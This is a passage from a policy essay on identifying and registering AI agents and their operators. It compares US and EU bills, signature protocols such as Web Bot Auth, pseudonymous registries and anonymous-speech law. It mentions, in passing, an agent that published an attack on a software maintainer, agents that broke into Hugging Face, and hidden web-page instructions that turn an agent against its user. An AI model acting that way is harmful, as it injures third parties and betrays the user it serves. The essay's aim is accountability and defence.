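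The bill would direct NIST to write standards for finding every agent on an organisation's network and listing it in a continuous inventory. The standards would also cover how to verify who built and operates each agent without relying on a vendor's word, monitor agents as they work and cut off their access. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* adds that NIST would have a year to write the standards, which would also cover tamper-proof logs. They would be voluntary for most organisations, but the bill would push federal contractors to meet them and build them into federal agencies' security programmes.

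This kind of registration does not create a central register. A company that found an unfamiliar agent on its network could check its own list, but an outsider like Shambaugh would have nowhere to look. Registration helps organisations that don't know what is running on their systems. Gottheimer's office points out that employees can start agents, and vendors can install them or embed them in other software, without telling the people responsible for the network.

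The inventory might have helped in the Medicare case, where the Australian government learned of the intrusion only from OpenAI's email. An intruding agent wouldn't be listed, but staff who know which agents belong on a network have a better chance of noticing one that doesn't. The inventory would also record who is supposed to be in charge of each of an organisation's own agents, much like the label on a remotely controlled amateur station.

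### Crawlers that have to identify themselves

Other legislators want disclosure when an agent arrives at a website. They mainly target crawlers, programs that visit many pages and copy what they find, often to supply AI companies. The *Stealth Bot Prohibition Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) also covers AI agents by name. Laurel Lee, a Florida Republican, introduced it as H.R. 9915 on July 23 with two co-sponsors, one from each party, and the House referred it to the Committee on Energy and Commerce.

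The *Stealth Bot Prohibition Act* (Representative Laurel Lee's office, 2026), in the version dated July 17, defines a "stealth bot" as one that visits a site without first disclosing its identity and purpose. Running one would be illegal only if it is reasonably likely to damage, impair or burden the site's technical or commercial operation. This is narrower than the description from Representative Foushee's office (2026), which says the bill requires crawlers to identify themselves and disclose their purpose. The bill would also ban intentionally disguising a bot as a human user in connection with generative AI, whether or not this harms the site. The FTC could seek up to $53,000 for each violation, and state attorneys general could also sue.

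The ban on posing as human in Lee's bill could cover some agents that Warner's bill misses. An agent that controls a person's browser usually looks to the website like that person. If Ruth's agent shopped this way and deliberately hid that it was software, she might not have to register under Warner's bill but could still violate Lee's. If both bills passed, operators would have more reason to use the official interface. Courts would still have to decide whether leaving the browser's normal settings unchanged counts as "intentionally" concealing that the agent is software.

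Lee's bill has no register, and identifying a bot doesn't necessarily identify its operator. The first disclosure the bill mentions is an accurate user-agent string, a line of text that identifies software to a website. "OpenClaw" could be accurate, but hundreds of thousands of people run that program. MJ Rathbun would probably have complied with most of the bill, since it didn't pretend to be human and mainly burdened Shambaugh rather than GitHub's operation.

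A New York bill would require slightly more, but only on news sites. Under the New York State Senate's text, a crawler would have to disclose the software's name, its version, "the company behind" it and every possible use of the content. If a hobbyist runs free software, that company, if there is one, is the developer, not the hobbyist. Bloomberg Government's *New York Becomes First State to Ban Bots That Scrape News Sites* (2026) explains that broadcasters supported the bill because many bots visit their sites unannounced. The legislature passed the bill in June, and the law firm Clark Hill, in *New York Ends Legislative Session Focused on Surveillance Pricing and Website Crawlers* (2026), expected Governor Kathy Hochul not to act on it until after the November election.

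The digital rights group EFF joined 18 civil society organisations in a letter to Hochul against the bill. They object that news companies could get subpoenas to find out who is behind unidentified automated traffic without showing any misconduct or injury. A state can thus make operators traceable without creating a register, by letting private parties demand their names from whoever holds them. A register with clear conditions for disclosure might protect operators better than such a subpoena.

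### The European Union's register

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the provider of most kinds of high-risk AI system to register itself and the system in an EU database before putting the system on the market. This duty doesn't depend on access to a platform. Public authorities that use such systems must register too. Most of the database is public, but entries on law enforcement, migration and border control go into a restricted part.

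Whether the EU AI Act requires a system to be registered depends on the system's purpose. An agent that screens job applicants could require registration, while one that submits code to a charting library normally wouldn't. A private company that uses a registered system generally has no entry of its own, and the Act's definition of a "deployer" excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. A rejected job applicant could therefore use the EU register to find out which company supplies a recruitment system, but the register would rarely identify the person running a particular agent.

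The Act's separate disclosure rule requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. People would still not know who operates the agent, as in the MJ Rathbun case.

### Legal benefits as a reason to register

Company law is one possible model for encouraging registration without requiring it of everyone. A person can sell bicycles without forming a company, but is then personally liable for the shop's debts. Someone who registers a company discloses some details and usually gets limited liability in exchange. A company that wants to sell shares to the public has to disclose far more. At each step the owner gives up some privacy for a legal benefit, and many people never need to go beyond the first.

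A tiered register for agents could follow the same pattern:

- *Unregistered.* The operator may run an agent but is fully liable for it, and websites and other intermediaries may turn it away.
- *Registered.* The operator gives a verified name and working contact details. In return, large platforms have to admit the agent on fair terms.
- *Registered and certified.* The operator also carries insurance, keeps logs for a fixed period and submits to inspections. In return, a court presumes that the operator took reasonable care, and might cap damages for harm that nobody could have foreseen.

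Parts of the amateur radio model already appear in other proposals. Warner's bill would give registered providers access and certified providers a presumption of compliance. An A-corp would receive legal powers in return for disclosing its owners.

The scheme is attractive because honest operators would register on their own, leaving officials with fewer people to look for. Ruth might register because suppliers' websites kept blocking her agent, or because her insurer gave her a discount. The tiers would also spare people who only want an agent to sort their files.

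But the benefits of registering have to matter to the people who cause harm. MJ Rathbun's operator wanted to run an anonymous experiment, and a cap on damages or a presumption of reasonable care does little for someone nobody can find. Access to GitHub would have been a better incentive, since the experiment depended on it. The scheme therefore relies on intermediaries refusing unregistered agents, and a site that profits from traffic may prefer to let them in.

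A cap on damages moves part of the loss from the operator to the victim. Compulsory insurance could cover ordinary claims, but a cap would give operators less reason to prevent the harms that lead to the largest ones. A presumption that the operator took reasonable care is safer, because the victim can still win by showing that the operator was careless. Little is known about which precautions work, so it would be sensible to start with access and postpone limits on liability until insurers have claims to study.

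### The measures compared

None of the AI agent measures below requires individuals to pass a test before running an agent, so none is equivalent to an amateur radio licence. The last row gives the American amateur radio rules for comparison.

| Measure | Who registers | What is checked | Who can see the record | What happens to the unregistered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI AGENT Act (introduced in the Senate) | Providers of agents that use large platforms' interfaces, including people who run their own | Possibly a self-attestation, with an evaluation within 180 days | Not specified in the draft | Platforms may refuse the agent, and the FTC may penalise its provider for using the interface |
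| Stop Rogue AI Act (introduced in the House) | Nobody centrally; organisations list agents on their own systems | Who built and operates each agent | Presumably the organisation | The organisation can block the agent |
| Stealth Bot Prohibition Act (introduced in the House) | Nobody; bots identify themselves | Nothing in advance | The website | Up to $53,000 per violation if an undisclosed bot is likely to burden a site; a separate ban covers posing as human |
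| New York crawler bill (passed by the legislature in June 2026) | Nobody; crawlers name their software and the company behind it | Nothing in advance | The news site | A violation if an undisclosed crawler would damage the site |
| EU AI Act (adopted in 2024) | Providers of most high-risk systems, and public authorities that use them | Mostly information that the registrant supplies | The public, with exceptions such as policing | Fines |
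| Tiered registration (an idea, not a bill) | Operators who want the legal benefits | More at each tier | Depends on the design | Full liability, and possible refusal by intermediaries |
| US amateur radio (in force) | Everyone who wants a station licence | An exam and contact details | The public | Transmitting is illegal except under a licensee's supervision |

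## How an agent can identify itself and its operator

A register of operators is useful only if someone who meets an agent can find the right entry. MJ Rathbun had a username, but it led only to an email address. Some methods of identifying an agent are stronger than others, and the stronger ones give counterparties more options.

### A label, a public name and a traceable pseudonym

The weakest form of identification is a label marking the agent as AI. A counterparty can then ignore the agent, check its work more carefully or send it to a separate queue. But the label is the same for every agent. Cloudflare points out that websites welcome some bots and want to keep out some humans, so knowing that a visitor is software isn't enough to decide whether to admit it.

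An agent or its operator can use the same public name everywhere, like a call sign, so that a counterparty can recognise it on a second visit, look up earlier complaints, warn other people and block it without blocking anyone else. In amateur radio, anyone can also look up a call sign in the register to find the licensee.

A traceable pseudonym hides the operator's name from the public but lets a registry reveal it under set conditions. A counterparty can confirm that somebody is responsible and complain through the registry, but can't identify that person on its own.

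| What a counterparty can do | AI label | Public name with an open register | Traceable pseudonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise the agent on its next visit | No | Yes | Yes |
| Compare experiences with other sites | No | Yes | Not if each site sees a different pseudonym |
| Confirm that someone is responsible | No | Yes | Yes |
| Learn the operator's name | No | At once | Only when the registry's conditions are met |

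### The 2024 proposal for agent IDs

Much of the current discussion goes back to *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), which proposed an ID for each "instance" of an AI system, roughly each separate chat session. The paper compares this ID to the tail number of a particular Boeing 747, which can be used to look up that aircraft's maintenance history. Two instances of the same model can behave very differently if their users gave them different instructions or an attacker hijacked one of them.

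The ID would combine a unique code with information about the instance. Chan and colleagues tentatively suggest including a description of the AI system, a database of incidents involving that system, and the IDs of any instances that created this one or were created by it. They would include the user's identity only when the stakes are high, and might show it only to government authorities.

In one scenario from Chan and colleagues, a user tells an agent to make scam phone calls, and the agent starts sub-agents at several AI companies to make the calls. The phone company records each sub-agent's ID, and the police follow the links back to the first agent and its user. Chan and colleagues concede that the police could also ask internet providers to trace the calls, so IDs might only save time here. They recommend limited experiments, mainly where agents make large payments or contact people,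 and want services to stay open to agents without IDs.

A later paper, *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, still leaves open where to require IDs and when an ID should be traceable to the user. Most of the systems that companies have deployed since 2024 are less specific than the proposal. They identify the company behind an agent, but usually not the instance or the user.

### Signed web requests

Most of these systems rely on digital signatures. The signer's software generates two linked numbers, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that it shares with everyone. It uses the private key to compute a signature for a particular message. Anyone with the public key can check the signature, but producing a valid one requires the private key. Changing the signed part of the message makes the signature invalid.

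Web Bot Auth applies this to visits to websites. Cloudflare published the proposal in May 2025, according to Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Web Bot Auth*. On September 1, 2026, a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, adopted a draft by Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*. It works as follows:

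1. The agent's provider creates a pair of keys and publishes the public one at a fixed address on a web domain it controls.
2. Whenever the agent requests a page, it attaches the signature, a list of what the signature covers and when it expires, and the address where the website can find the public key.
3. The website fetches the key and keeps a copy for later visits.
4. If the signature is valid, the website knows that the request came from someone who holds a key published at that address. It can then admit, slow down or block that sender.

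No authority issues the keys. Ruth, the bicycle-shop owner, could create her own if she had a domain name and the right software. A scammer could do the same, and could also drop one address and start again at another. Meunier and Major accept this because they designed the protocol to let honest agents identify themselves to websites.

The signature must cover the site's domain name, but it doesn't have to cover the page or any text the agent submits. Someone who intercepts a request could therefore reuse its signature on the same site until the signature expires. The draft recommends that signatures last no more than 24 hours, while Cloudflare suggests about a minute.

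A consumer agent's signature usually identifies the company that runs the platform, not the customer using it. In the "signed agents" category described in Cloudflare's *The age of agents*, an end user directs the agent, but its platform signs the requests. If one customer's agent floods a site with spam, the site may have to choose between tolerating it and blocking everyone who uses that platform. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) describes the same difficulty for the server, which sees an intermediary and not the user.

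In November 2026, sites gained a partial solution, a "Hashed User ID" that lets them act against one account behind a shared agent, according to Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*. The name suggests that the ID is a code computed from the customer's account details, and that a site can't easily reverse it. If the agent company can match the code to an account, the code works as a traceable pseudonym, with the company as the registry.

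### What the user has allowed

A shop also needs to know what the user has permitted an agent to do. A delegation credential records this. The most common kind comes from OAuth, a standard that lets a program use someone's account on a service without the password. The user approves the program's request, and the service issues a token, a piece of data that grants limited access for a limited time.

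OAuth's designers expected a person to be present, with a single program acting for them. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) explains that agents often reuse their user's token, so the service can't tell the agent from the user. An "on-behalf-of" token fixes this by naming the user and the agent in separate fields. If Ruth's agent ordered the wrong tyres, the shop's records would show that the agent placed the order on Ruth's behalf.

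An ordinary token works for anyone who steals it. A stronger kind works only if the agent also signs each request with its private key. There is also a standard for sending approval requests to absent users' phones. Otsuka and colleagues doubt that this can keep up with agents that make many requests. Yan's experiment gives another reason for doubt, since participants who had chosen to be asked mostly approved actions they had never wanted.

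Delegation gets harder when agents pass work to one another. Each step should narrow the permission, so if Ruth lets her agent spend $200, it may let another agent spend $50 but not $500. Otsuka and colleagues found no standard ready for general use that lets every service along such a chain trace the permission back to the person who first gave it. Services also lack a shared vocabulary for comparing permissions, so software can't reliably check whether a step has widened one.

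Loosemore (2026), in *Know Your Agent*, turns these ideas into a routine for businesses and public services. Before any consequential action, the service checks the operator's signature and whether the user's permission covers that exact action. It then applies its own limits, such as a spending cap or a fresh request for confirmation, and gives the user a receipt for challenging the result. The service's own limits matter most because some agents work inside a customer's browser and look just like the customer.

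### Decentralised identifiers and registries

A decentralised identifier is a name that its holder creates from a public key, without asking a company or government for it. The name leads to a document listing the holder's public keys and contact points. Other organisations can then issue signed statements about the holder, called verifiable credentials. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who is the 'I' in AI?* that decentralised identifiers suit agents better than names from a central registrar, because agents can copy themselves and disappear very quickly on platforms that don't trust one another.

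A licence could be such a credential. The examining body would sign a statement that an operator had passed, and the operator's agents would present it to websites. An agent could use a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical method of proving a claim without revealing the data behind it, to show that its operator held a valid licence without naming the operator.

Ramil and colleagues want to identify the model as well, because someone could build a good reputation with one model and then secretly swap in a malicious one. Their framework ties the agent's identity to a fingerprint of its model, measurements of its behaviour, its keys and a responsible human.

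The last two are useful for licensing, but the model fingerprint would be awkward in practice. An operator who rents a commercial model can't compute its fingerprint, because the provider doesn't share the model's parameters. MJ Rathbun's operator also switched between models, and many honest operators will switch when a better or cheaper one comes out. When an agent changes models, it should probably keep its identity and have the change added to its record.

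Registries gather information about agents in one place. Google's A2A, a protocol for communication between agents, lets an agent publish a card that lists its name, its skills and how to authenticate to it. The operator writes the card, and nobody else has to confirm it. The IETF draft *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026) proposes a similar card that would work with Web Bot Auth and include the agent's purpose, keys and expected request rate.

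Esther Dyson, the founding chair of ICANN, which oversees internet domain names, supports a stricter registry. The Agent Community Foundation, which she advises, wants to run web addresses ending in ".agent" and make registrants meet transparency and liability requirements. Dyson would also make them carry liability insurance. People could read and remember an address such as "ruthsbikes.agent", which would make it more like a call sign than a string of random characters is. ICANN may not decide who will run the registry until 2027, and commercial bidders could win it instead.

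On its site, Agent Community, the foundation criticises Cloudflare's list of trusted bots as centralised. Operators must apply, comply with Cloudflare's policy and generate enough traffic to qualify. The foundation has an interest in promoting an alternative, but a traffic threshold would be a problem for a hobbyist with one agent. Akamai also verifies signatures and lets its customers decide what to do with signed traffic.

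### The pairwise pseudonym scheme

The fullest proposal for a traceable pseudonym came from a workshop on August 8 and 9, 2026, with 25 participants from universities, AI companies, standards bodies and regulators. Hadfield and colleagues set three requirements for the system. Checks should be stricter for more consequential actions, just as people need identification to open a bank account but not to pay in cash. The system should collect little data and cause little friction. It should handle agents that split, copy themselves or merge, whether they exist for 20 milliseconds or 20 years.

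The scheme has four main parts:

- *The identifier.* An agent registers with a third-party registry, which ties it to a responsible legal person, either a human or an organisation. The agent receives a pairwise pseudonymous identifier, or PPID, which doesn't reveal who that person is.
- *The profile.* The registry also holds a profile of the agent. It should list the models and other components the agent uses, the tests they have undergone, the agent's provider, the responsible person, and what the agent may do and who authorised it. Some industries could add further details, such as the agent's goal.
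- *Optional checks.* A counterparty can ignore the agent's identity, confirm only that it has a PPID, or ask for particular parts of its profile. The agent may decide whether to permit such a query, and the counterparty can presumably refuse to deal with an agent that says no.
- *Escrow.* A neutral third party can hold the sensitive data, including the link between the PPID and the responsible person. It would disclose some or all of this only through due process of law, if the agent's actions had caused harm.

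In existing login systems, "pairwise" means that each website sees a different identifier for the same user. If agents used pairwise identifiers, two shops could not combine their records on Ruth. They also could not use an identifier to warn each other about her agent, whereas radio amateurs can do this with a call sign. The registry could make up for this by counting complaints across all of an operator's identifiers and telling counterparties when there have been several.

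Hadfield and colleagues want industry to start with existing standards but don't specify who would run the registries. If several registries compete for customers, a dishonest operator will choose the one that checks least. Counterparties would then need to know which registries to trust, and some outside body would have to audit them.

### From registration to disclosure

Suppose Ruth's agent needs digital repair manuals for old bicycles, which a small online publisher sells for $60 a year. Because the manuals are digital, the publisher doesn't need a delivery address, which would reveal who Ruth was even without the scheme. This example fills in some details that the scheme leaves open.

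Ruth gives a registry her name, proof of identity and contact details, and authorises her agent to spend up to $100 per order. The registry gives an escrow company the record linking her to the agent's identifiers and keeps only a way to forward messages to her. When the agent visits the publisher's site, it signs its requests and presents a PPID. The publisher confirms that the PPID is valid, asks whether the agent may spend $60 and accepts the order, and Ruth's card company pays.

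That weekend a download fails, and the agent retries it so many times that the site goes down for two days. The publisher loses about $4,000 in sales. Its logs show the same PPID on every request, so it blocks that PPID and complains to the registry, which forwards the complaint to Ruth. She stops the agent but refuses to pay. The publisher takes its logs to court, and a judge orders the escrow company to release her name and address.

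| Step | Publisher learns | Registry learns | Escrow company learns | Ruth learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | Nothing | Ruth's identity, and what her agent may do | Which identifiers are hers | The registry's terms |
| First visit | The agent has a responsible person behind it | The publisher checked a PPID | Nothing | Nothing, unless she reads her logs |
| Purchase | The agent may spend $60 | The publisher asked about spending | Nothing | The publisher's name and the price |
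| Complaint | The registry has forwarded its message | What the publisher alleges | Nothing | What her agent did, and the claimed loss |
| Disclosure | Ruth's name and address | The case went to court | The court's order | The publisher knows who she is |

The card company knew Ruth's name from the start, so the publisher could instead have asked the court to order the company to disclose it. The scheme is most useful where no money changes hands, as in the attack on Shambaugh. But a site that sells nothing also has less reason to check an agent's identity before letting it in.

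Shambaugh might have gained more from the forwarded complaint than from a court order. A lawsuit is slow and expensive, and he might not have been able to show a financial loss. A message through a registry could have reached the operator on the first day. Chan and colleagues describe a similar use, in which services report a malfunctioning agent to the company running it so that the company can shut it down.

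### Comparison with a spoken call sign

A spoken call sign is easy to hear but also easy to fake. A digital signature is very hard to forge, but people need software to check it, and usually only the website handling the request receives it. If MJ Rathbun had signed its requests to GitHub, people reading its comments there would not have known unless GitHub chose to show it.

In a good system, the agent would sign its requests, and the platform would check the signature and show a short, readable name beside whatever the agent posts. Shambaugh could then have quoted the name in a complaint, and impostors couldn't have used it without the signing key.

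American amateurs must identify themselves at least every ten minutes, but that interval makes little sense for software that can contact thousands of people in that time. Web Bot Auth attaches a signature to each request. A busy site can verify the agent once and give it a temporary pass, which saves computing, but the pass could be stolen. People need an agent to identify itself much less often. It could do so in its first message to each person and on everything it publishes, since posts get copied and people may read them months later.

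### Stolen keys, lent identities and copies

Someone who steals an agent's private key can sign as that agent. Under Web Bot Auth, the owner can respond only by removing the matching public key from the published list. Websites keep copies of the list, so each site accepts the stolen key until it next refreshes its copy. In an example from Meunier and Major, a site may keep its copy for a day. An agent can do a lot of damage in that time, so a registry for licensed operators would need a faster way to announce that a key is no longer valid.

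An impostor can also succeed without stealing a key if a website fails to record which address each key came from. The site could then accept a valid signature made with the impostor's own key and attribute the request to whatever address the impostor claims.

An operator might also lend their identifier to a friend or sell its use. Chan and colleagues expect the risk to the lender's reputation to discourage this, but admit that it is hard to prevent, much like adults buying alcohol for minors. A rule like amateur radio's on shared responsibility would make a registered operator answer for anything done under their identifier until they report it stolen. Investigators should still look for other evidence, since Chan and colleagues warn that relying too heavily on IDs could lead to accusations against innocent users.

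Copying an agent raises the question of when the copy counts as a different agent. Chan and colleagues suggest that a saved session should keep its ID when the user reopens it. If the user splits a conversation into two branches, each should get a new ID linked to the original. They recognise that a user could avoid the link by pasting the old conversation into a new session. This is less of a problem for licensing, because every copy can be traced to the same operator even if nobody knows which copy came first.

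Agents that last for milliseconds can get credentials automatically instead of each filling in a registration form. Large companies already use a system called SPIFFE to do this for ordinary programs. A trusted service on each machine checks what a new program is, for example by inspecting the software package it came from, and then issues it a short-lived certificate. An operator could register once and let such a service issue certificates to thousands of brief agents, all traceable to that registration. If agents from two operators merged, the new agent should carry both operators' identifiers until one operator accepted responsibility.

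### What a valid identifier leaves open

A valid identifier shows that the sender holds a particular key. Meunier and Major stress that it doesn't show who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether anyone has authorised the request. A registry can supply the operator's name, but knowing the name doesn't make the agent safe. Even if OpenAI's agents had signed every request they sent to Hugging Face, they could still have broken in.

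Otsuka and colleagues explain this by distinguishing the container from its content. Current methods verify the container, such as a certificate or a token, but they can't verify the content, which includes the model's instructions and what it is about to do. An agent might pass every check and then read a web page with hidden instructions that turn it against its user. *Intent, Not Identity* (Reyzelman, 2026) compares this limitation to knowing who is at the door without knowing whether to open it.

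An identifier can still make harm less likely over time. A site can record how each agent behaves and give more access to agents with good records, and operators may take more care if they expect victims to find them. Neither effect helps on a new agent's first visit, when it has no record, so the site has to rely on the limits it sets on agents.

### Adoption and gaps in the standards

Several large companies now sign some of their agents' requests. According to Rijo (2026), in *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test*, OpenAI's ChatGPT agent does so, as do agents that use Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore. Google calls its signing experimental, signs only a subset of requests and advises websites to keep using older checks by default. Visa and Mastercard worked with Cloudflare to build agent payment systems on the same technology. Rijo also reports that Meta's agent, Muse, began signing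 around October 12, but that few of its requests were signed by the end of that month.

Machines now send more than 57% of all web requests, by Rijo's figure, but only a small share of requests are signed so far. Meunier and Major caution that an unsigned request could come from a person, an honest bot or someone trying to hide, so a missing signature is not evidence of anything. A website that blocked all unsigned traffic today would turn away most of its human visitors.

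Identification is also poor inside organisations. According to figures cited by Otsuka and colleagues, only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as having their own identities, while 45.6% run them on shared access keys. If ten agents share a key and one deletes a database, the log may not show which one did it. The company would still be responsible to outsiders, but its staff might not know which agent to stop.

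The same review assessed ten standards, regulations and guidelines and found that none covers an agent's identity from registration to retirement. It rated only SPIFFE and a related standard as ready for use, but these identify a running program and don't determine what it may do. An IETF draft meant to combine existing standards had only a placeholder for its security section.

Otsuka and colleagues identify five gaps that current technology and regulation leave open:

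- Nobody can verify that what an agent intends to do matches what its user wanted.
- Responsibility gets lost when agents delegate to other agents.
- An agent's identity isn't firmly tied to the software behind it, which someone can copy or change.
- Governance is opaque and hard to enforce.
- Identity systems may be difficult to sustain in operation.

They conclude that more engineering alone won't close these gaps and that the field needs basic research. That is probably too pessimistic for the narrower job of finding an operator. A registry can record who registered an agent without predicting the agent's behaviour, and a single agent with one operator raises no delegation problem. Chains of agents from several companies are an obstacle, because a victim may be able to identify only the last agent.

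There is also little evidence yet on whether any of this works at scale. In November 2025, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) judged in the *International AI Safety Report* that identity systems for agents were at an early stage and that it was too soon to know whether they would be effective or practical. Companies have since deployed signatures much more widely, but have mostly tested whether a website can recognise a cooperative company's agent. A harder test would be whether someone like Shambaugh could use an identifier to reach an operator who prefers not to answer.

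## The costs to anonymity and privacy

An identifier that leads a victim to an operator can also lead a stalker, an employer or the secret police to one. How much privacy an operator loses depends on who can connect the identifier to a name.

### Anonymous to whom

An operator is anonymous to the public if strangers who read the agent's posts can't tell whose agent it is. Anonymity from a counterparty, such as a website the agent uses, is harder to keep because the counterparty also sees logs and payment details. Anonymity from the state is hardest to keep, since investigators can order several companies to hand over records and then combine the records.

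MJ Rathbun's operator was anonymous to the public and to Shambaugh, but perhaps not to a determined police force. GitHub, the email service and the model providers would each have had some records, and police could have traced a payment to any of them back to the operator.

| Identifier | Anonymity from the public | Anonymity from a counterparty | Anonymity from the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI label | Kept | Kept | Kept |
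| Username backed by an email address | Usually kept | Usually kept | Often lost once investigators get the companies' records |
| Call sign with an open register | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| Traceable pseudonym | Kept unless disclosure makes the name public | Kept until the registry's conditions are met | Only as strong as those conditions |
| Anonymous proof of a licence | Kept | Kept | Partly kept, since the issuer knows who holds licences |

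Operators can lose privacy before anyone learns their names. Suppose Ruth, the bicycle-shop owner, has an agent that uses the same identifier everywhere. A data broker could work out that one person had contacted a divorce lawyer, asked about a small flat and booked a clinic appointment. A single order with a delivery address would then link Ruth's name to all of it. Giving each site a different pseudonym prevents this.

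Police can already trace many operators if they have the time and enough court orders. A register would reduce that work to one request, which would help victims. But the work also limits how many people a government can trace, and a register would remove that limit.

### Who has reason to run an agent unnamed

A whistleblower could use an agent to remove identifying details from documents and contact several journalists. A dissident could have one translate banned news and repost it whenever a censor deletes it. Someone planning to leave a violent partner might want an agent to look for housing and a lawyer without using the couple's shared accounts. Security researchers sometimes need to report a flaw to a company that might sue them. Many other people have nothing to fear but would rather not have their errands linked.

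These people are hiding from different parties. The abuse victim is mainly hiding from one private individual, and the researcher from the company with the flaw. A traceable pseudonym could protect both, as well as a whistleblower hiding from a private employer, if the registry is careful about whom it tells. It would do little for a dissident, or for a civil servant exposing a government's misconduct, because the government may control when identities are disclosed.

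Registering agents restricts anonymity less than banning anonymous posting would, because most people who want to remain anonymous could still do the same things by hand without giving a name. This argument is weaker for people who depend on an agent because of a disability or because they don't know the language. It will get weaker for everyone if agents become the normal way to deal with businesses and public offices.

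Security researchers are a difficult case because their work can look like an attack. A website owner who sees an unnamed agent testing the login page can't tell whether its operator plans to report a weakness or exploit it. A researcher who wants to test other people's systems has a weaker claim to complete anonymity than one who only wants to send a warning.

### Radio amateurs' names and addresses

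American amateur radio operators give up all three kinds of anonymity, because anyone can look up a call sign in the FCC's public database and find a name and mailing address. Amateurs once looked each other up in printed callbooks, which few other people had reason to own. Now websites copy the records, and typing a call sign into a search engine can bring up the operator's home address.

In online discussions, some people say the public register is their only reason for not getting a licence, and amateurs complain that it makes it easy for a stranger to expose or harass them. The evidence is anecdotal. Nobody seems to have counted how often harassers use the register, and licensing statistics don't include the people who stay away because of it.

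The usual workaround is a post office box, which the FCC accepts because it only needs an address that receives mail. The box hides the licensee's home address but not their name, and they have to keep paying for it. Other websites may also still show the old address if the licensee rents the box after getting a licence. Germany's regulator also publishes a list of call signs, but it lets licensees keep their names and addresses out of it. Listeners there can still complain to the regulator about a station, so a call sign can serve its main purpose without a public home address.

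An open register would expose the operators of AI agents more than it exposes amateurs. Amateurs reach whoever is listening, and the rules limit them to hobby use. An agent's posts can stay online for years and may concern abortion, a war or somebody's employer. Even an operator who was only careless could face a disproportionate response. If MJ Rathbun's username had led to a street address, people angry about the attack on Shambaugh could have turned up at the operator's door.

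### Anonymous speech in American law

The US Supreme Court has repeatedly struck down laws that made people identify themselves before speaking. *Talley v. California* (1960) concerned a man whom Los Angeles had fined $10 for distributing handbills that called for a boycott of businesses over discrimination in hiring. The handbills lacked the names and addresses of the people behind them. The Court held that the identification rule would deter people from distributing such literature, and noted that persecuted groups throughout history had criticised their rulers anonymously.

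Margaret McIntyre distributed leaflets against a proposed school tax in Ohio, some of them signed only "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers". The state fined her $100 under a law against anonymous campaign literature. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 7–2 in her favor. Ohio argued that the law helped prevent fraud and libel, but the state already had laws against false statements, and this one applied to truthful leaflets too. The Court did not rule out a narrower identification rule.

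The permit rule in *Watchtower Bible & Tract Society v. Village of Stratton* (2002) is the closest of the three to a register of operators. An Ohio village required anyone going door to door for a cause to first get a permit from the mayor's office, which meant giving a name. Jehovah's Witnesses challenged the rule and won 8–1. The permit was free and the mayor had little discretion to refuse it, but the Court still objected that the rule took away anonymity and prevented spontaneous speech. It also doubted that the rule would stop criminals, who could knock on doors under another pretext.

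A court may strike down a register even if the names in it are kept confidential. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the US Supreme Court struck down a California rule that charities must give the state's attorney general the names of their major donors. The state had promised to keep the names private but had accidentally put nearly 2,000 of the forms online. The majority's main objection was that California collected names from every charity and rarely used them to investigate fraud.

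Governments can require amateur radio operators to use call signs partly because courts treat radio differently from other forms of speech. In *Red Lion Broadcasting v. FCC* (1969), the Supreme Court reasoned that frequencies are scarce, so nobody has the same right to broadcast as to speak or publish. The Court declined to extend that reasoning to the internet in *Reno v. ACLU* (1997). A legislature that copied the radio rules for AI agents would therefore need a different justification.

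### Agents that publish, message, code and buy

The leaflet cases apply most clearly when a person writes something and has an agent distribute it. The agent then serves the same purpose as a printing press, and a law requiring the author to register first would look much like Stratton's permit requirement.

It's less clear what happens when the agent decides what to write. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), Justice Amy Coney Barrett questioned whether a human has made an expressive choice if a platform leaves its decisions about content to an AI. In a 2025 ruling at an early stage of a case against Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida wasn't prepared to hold that a chatbot's output is speech. To claim the protection that McIntyre had, MJ Rathbun's operator would probably have to accept the attack on Shambaugh as their own speech, even though they have denied ordering or reading it.

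Messages to individuals get less protection when a machine sends them in bulk. Federal law already requires phone messages in a recorded or artificial voice to begin by naming whoever is responsible for the call. In 2024 the FCC confirmed that AI-generated voices count as artificial. An agent that phones people in a synthetic voice is therefore already subject to something like a call sign rule, though there is no register of operators. Extending the rule to unsolicited written messages would be a fairly small step, at least for advertising.

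Computer code is partly expression. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The following year, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, another appeals court allowed restrictions aimed at what a program does when it runs. Submitting code to matplotlib for discussion is closer to speech than running a command that deletes a stranger's database, which is conduct that a government can regulate with little difficulty from the cases on anonymous leaflets.

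Purchases are the easiest activity to regulate. The Court suggested in *Watchtower* that the village might have had a better case if its permit had covered only commercial activity and requests for money. But some purchases, such as a banned book or a ticket to a political meeting, reveal a person's beliefs. The donor case shows that courts take this kind of disclosure seriously when money goes to a cause.

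A universal licence for agents would therefore be vulnerable in court, mainly because it would cover publishing. A narrower rule for agents that spend money, enter other people's systems or contact strangers in bulk would have a better chance of surviving. The First Amendment restricts governments, so GitHub could choose to require names, but a law ordering it to do so would raise the same constitutional problem.

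### South Korea's real-name rule

From July 2007, South Korea required websites with more than 300,000 visitors a day to verify people's identities before letting them post, using the registration number that the government gives each resident. *Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors*, by Cho and Kim, traces the rule to a 2005 measure for election forums and describes its extension in 2009 to sites with more than 100,000 visitors a day. The number of sites covered rose from 37 to 153. Most of them still let people post under nicknames, which the law made traceable.

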